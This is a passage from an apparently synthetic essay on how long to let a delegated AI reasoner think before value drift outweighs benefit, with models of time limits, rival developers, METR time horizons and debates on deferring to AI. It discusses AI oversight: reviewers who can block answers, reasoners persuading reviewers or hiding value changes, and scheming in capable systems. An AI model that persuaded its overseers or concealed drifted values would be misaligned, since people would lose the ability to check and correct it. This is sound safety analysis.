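When *D* is 100, the first hour adds about 0.1 to both benefit and expected damage. Later hours add less benefit and almost the same damage, so no running time is worthwhile. Running over the limit can also be worse than never asking, because with *D* at 10, the expected damage exceeds the whole value of the answer after about 105 hours.

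### Changing the assumptions

Nobody knows the hazard rate of a real reasoner, and underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it. Suppose *D* is 10 and the foundation stops at 23 hours because it believes the rate is 0.001. If the true rate is 0.0001, it could have continued to 46 hours, but stopping early reduces the expected value by only 0.065. If the true rate is 0.01, it should not have delegated at all, and its expected loss is 1.17, more than a perfect answer is worth. A foundation that considers all three rates equally likely should stop after about 11 hours.

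The hazard probably also depends on the task. It might be 0.0001 for checking statistics and 0.005 for weighing pain against years of life. With *D* at 10, the best thinking time for the second task is seven hours, and the net value is 0.16. Difficult questions also tend to take longer to think through. If the benefit grows ten times as slowly, as 1 − exp(−*T*/100), a hazard of 0.001 is too high for delegation to be worthwhile when *D* is 10. When *D* is 1, the foundation should allow 256 hours, although the reasoner then has a 23% chance of ending with changed values.

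If the hazard instead falls during a run, as in the earlier pattern, no amount of thinking time is worthwhile when *D* is 10. Even one hour does more harm than good, because the first hour is the most dangerous.

So far we have assumed, unrealistically, that a narrower answer is just as useful as a full one. Suppose instead that a *k*-bit answer keeps only a fraction 1 − 2^(−*k*/2) of the benefit, so every two extra bits halve the lost benefit. Suppose also that *D* is 2^*k*/32, so *D* doubles with each extra bit.

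| Bits | Possible answers | Best thinking time | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 62 hours | 0.29 |
| 3 | 8 | 56 hours | 0.63 |
| 6 | 64 | 38 hours | 0.78 |
| 9 | 512 | 18 hours | 0.51 |
| 12 | 4,096 | Don't delegate | 0 |

The best combination is six bits of output and 38 hours of thinking. With one bit, the reasoner can think safely for a long time but has hardly any way to use what it learns. With nine bits, it has to stop before it has thought the question through.

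A fixed *D* also leaves out what a changed reasoner might do with extra time. The reasoner can quickly find the worst of 32 programmes, so another week may not make it more dangerous. But if it can write 300 pages, it could use the week to make them more persuasive. *D* would then grow with thinking time, and the foundation should stop sooner than the tables suggest.

### The temptation to wait another day

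A similar choice arises in an economic model of value drift, where successive generations face one irreversible decision, such as which climate technology to invest in. Each generation either decides or leaves the decision to the next, and the last has to decide. Waiting brings more knowledge about the world but passes the decision to people with different preferences.

In the worked model, a reasoner's values stay the same until they suddenly change. In the basic version of the economic model, preferences are certain to change, but gradually and predictably. The loss from a decision grows with the square of its distance from what a generation wanted, so a short delay does little harm but a long one can do a lot.

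This can lead to repeated postponement. Suppose the foundation's reasoner must answer by day 9. Each day of reading reduces its loss from ignorance by 2.5, and its values move by one unit. On any day, waiting one more day changes the loss by 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, and waiting two days changes it by 4 − 5 = −1, so either is better than answering at once. Waiting three days changes it by 9 − 7.5 = +1.5, which is worse.

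If the reasoner plans each day to answer tomorrow, and assumes it will do so, it will postpone until day 9. By its day 0 values, that is worse than answering immediately by 81 − 22.5 = 58.5. *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (2008) calls this the naive strategy. Each decision-maker acts as if it could bind its successors to its plan, but they no longer consider that plan the best one.

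A reasoner with more foresight makes the opposite mistake and answers too soon. It foresees that it would postpone again on days 7 and 8, so waiting on day 6 would mean waiting three days, and it would answer on day 6 instead. For the same reason, it would answer on day 3 rather than wait until day 6, and on day 0 rather than wait until day 3. It therefore answers without reading anything, although one day of reading would have been better.

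The economic model's main result is that early generations decide too soon because they expect later ones to wait too long, even though every generation may want to wait a little. Payments that reward early generations for their patience could solve the problem, but later generations would have to fund them. The result also depends on the loss growing with the square of the distance. If the loss grew in proportion to the distance, either everyone would postpone or the first generation would decide at once.

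A principal can enforce a time limit by stopping the computer, whereas the generations in the model can't bind their successors. If the foundation fixes the limit at one day, the reasoner can use the whole day without having to account for what it would do on day 2. But the foundation must keep to the limit, because if it grants an extension whenever one more day looks worthwhile, it too will end up on day 9.

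The economic model counts the values of every generation equally, so a planner who wants the best overall result will usually prefer to decide later, as long as knowledge keeps growing. A principal who trusts only the reasoner's original values would stop sooner. The model also treats value drift as having outside causes, whereas a delegated reasoner's values may change because of what it learns.

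### Half-finished thoughts and missing reasons

In the worked model, every extra hour improves an unchanged reasoner's answer, but real reflection can make an answer worse before making it better. Carlsmith's believer in average welfare would give up her view if she saw what it implies about a world of dreadful lives. A reasoner might adopt the average view in hour 15 and notice this problem only in hour 30. If the foundation stopped the reasoner after 23 hours, it would rank the programmes by a principle that it was about to reject. The directors' rough intuitions might have served the patients better.

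The foundation could ask for one answer after an hour and another at the end, and look more closely if they disagree. This wouldn't show which answer was right, but it would prevent the directors from mistaking unfinished reasoning for a settled conclusion. Letting the reasoner decide when it has finished would suit the question better than a fixed limit, but it can nearly always find another consideration to examine.

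A short answer also leaves out the reasoning that could reveal a mistake or a change in values. Suppose that, before anyone acted on the answers, people who read the full reasoning would catch 90% of the reasoners whose values had changed. Reading would then cut the expected damage from 10 to 1, as much as the narrower output did in the worked model, and the foundation would still have its full report. But a persuasive report might convert its readers instead, and reading it would then increase the damage.

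The foundation could show the reasoning only to reviewers who can block the answer but not change it. The directors would see the number and whether the reviewers approved it. If the reasoner persuaded the reviewers to approve a bad programme, the result would be no worse than with no reviewers. This works only if blocking an answer is harmless and the reviewers can't act on the report in other ways. The written reasoning must also be honest enough to reveal a change, and someone has to pay the reviewers.

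Splitting the question can reduce the time each reasoner needs, but knowledge that doesn't fit into messages gets lost. All these precautions make delegation slower, more expensive or less useful, which puts a careful principal at a disadvantage against a careless one.

### Rivals who relax the limits

The disadvantage is greatest when somebody else bears most of the damage. Suppose several AI developers delegate similar questions, and each gets the full benefit of its own answer but bears only a tenth of the damage. If *D* is 10, each developer acts as if *D* were 1 and lets its reasoner think for 47 hours instead of 23. Its own benefit rises from 0.90 to 0.99, while the total expected damage rises from 0.23 to 0.45. If *D* is 100, nobody should delegate, but each developer would still allow 23 hours, for an expected net loss of 1.4.

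Relaxing a limit becomes more tempting as AI systems become able to do longer tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% *time horizon* as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model would probably succeed half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth in a year. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that by November 2026 recent models could finish tasks that take a human about a working week.

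A time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the model thinks. AI agents are usually several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. Horizons still help show how much usefulness a time limit sacrifices, because METR counts only work that people can't easily divide. A thousand separate one-hour problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. When the horizon is one hour, restricting agents to one-hour tasks sacrifices little, since they would fail at most longer ones anyway, but when it is a working week, the same restriction rules out a lot of work that a rival's agents can do.

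The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons' actual lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation. But a systematic error in the human completion times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Equal increases on METR's scale also don't always represent equal progress. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

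Models have done less well on work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments, and that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The newest models came close, though. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

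The horizon also differs between test tasks and ordinary work. Faisal describes an estimate by the investor Ramez Naam, who used company data to put the real-world horizon for an 80% success rate at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives figures 33 and 41 times as high.

Competitive pressure is therefore strongest at present in work like programming, where automatic checks already catch many bad answers. It is weaker for moral and strategic questions, because the models are less useful there. But a company used to giving agents week-long programming jobs may start giving them week-long strategic questions too, before it has any comparable way to check the answers.

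### When refusing to delegate is too slow

In the Redwood Research essay on deferring to AI systems, Greenblatt expects it to become increasingly uncompetitive, and eventually infeasible, to avoid deferring on more and more decisions. AI systems as capable as top human experts might run more than thirty times as fast as people. They could still ask humans for advice, but waiting for replies might eventually become impractical. If developers cannot get more time, he thinks fully deferring to such systems is probably their best option, though he says rushing it would be hugely risky.

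He describes caution as a tax on each advance in capability. The tax is the extra effort needed to keep the systems aligned and wise enough to be trusted, as a percentage of the effort that produced the advance. It could be close to zero if somebody finds methods that keep working as systems improve, or far above 100%. At 100%, a developer with the same resources as its rivals would need six months to do what they do in three, so it would need a three-month lead to avoid falling behind.

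The systems could also gain some of that time, for example by arranging agreements between rivals or sharing safety methods with them. If the first systems to take over are good enough, Greenblatt guesses they have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a lead of about a month. That estimate depends on those systems having good judgement in areas where people can't check it, and models were weakest in those areas in METR's tests.

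Greenblatt would defer to systems only slightly more capable than the minimum needed for the job, because more capable ones are harder to oversee and more likely to be scheming. But rivals may again push developers to move faster. He notes that a developer may sometimes reduce overall risk by building systems it can't be confident are aligned, if they are needed to deal with a greater danger from elsewhere.

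### Separating deliberation from competition

Christiano has proposed a way for people to think slowly without losing to those who don't. He worries that competition pushes people to delegate to whichever AI is available first and to adopt whichever ideas spread best. Stopping all competition while people deliberate would be very hard, because it would mean halting even economic growth that could give someone an advantage later.

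His alternative is to let AI systems compete on people's behalf. Two rivals, Alice and Bob, each have an AI that earns money, defends them and gathers resources. Alice and Bob meanwhile work out what they want at their own pace, then tell their AI systems how to use the resources. This reverses the foundation's arrangement, since the people keep the hard question and delegate nearly everything else. They can think for years, but their AI systems need very broad powers to act. If those systems are misaligned, the most competitive ones may decide the future instead of the people.

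Christiano thinks delay in itself would do very little harm. He estimated that each year of waiting before settling space would lose about a billionth of the value at stake. On that view, almost the only reason to hurry is competition from rivals.

Even aligned AI would not completely separate deliberation from competition. People need to talk to each other to deliberate well, but rivals can use the same conversations to manipulate them. Competition could also move faster than deliberation. Alice and Bob might agree to treat each other fairly while neither knows who will end up more powerful. But if they deliberate slowly while their AI systems compete quickly, one of them may be far ahead before they reach an agreement, and would then have less reason to make it.

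Wei Dai replied that human deliberation may have progressed this far only because of competition. Good habits of reasoning spread partly by conquest and partly because societies adopted them to keep up with richer or stronger neighbours. Without that pressure, standards of argument might drift at random. People also argue and think partly to gain status and allies, so it isn't clear what would motivate them to do so once AI systems did their competing for them.

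Christiano agreed that competition provides a useful check and that removing it is frightening, but he saw little evidence that societies get permanently stuck with bad ideas. He guessed that deliberation mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid would lose about 10% of the future's potential value, and that mistakes that are harder to avoid would lose another 10%. Dai thought the loss could easily be more than half. He pointed to people he had considered sensible who had recently become certain of false political claims, and asked why anyone should expect them to recover.

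The time limit should be looser if Christiano is right about recovery, since more thought would give a misguided reasoner a chance to find its mistake. If Dai is right, a reasoner isolated for a long time may need regular contact with something outside itself that can prove it wrong. The foundation can check its reasoning about medical programmes against their results, but it has no similar check for a question about what medicine is for.

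Christiano's main worry within the first 10% is that people will use AI to lock in a poor view before they have had time to abandon it. He is inclined to restrict some of the binding commitments that AI would make possible. Reversible decisions have a smaller *D*, so this restriction would make mistakes less harmful however long the deliberation takes.
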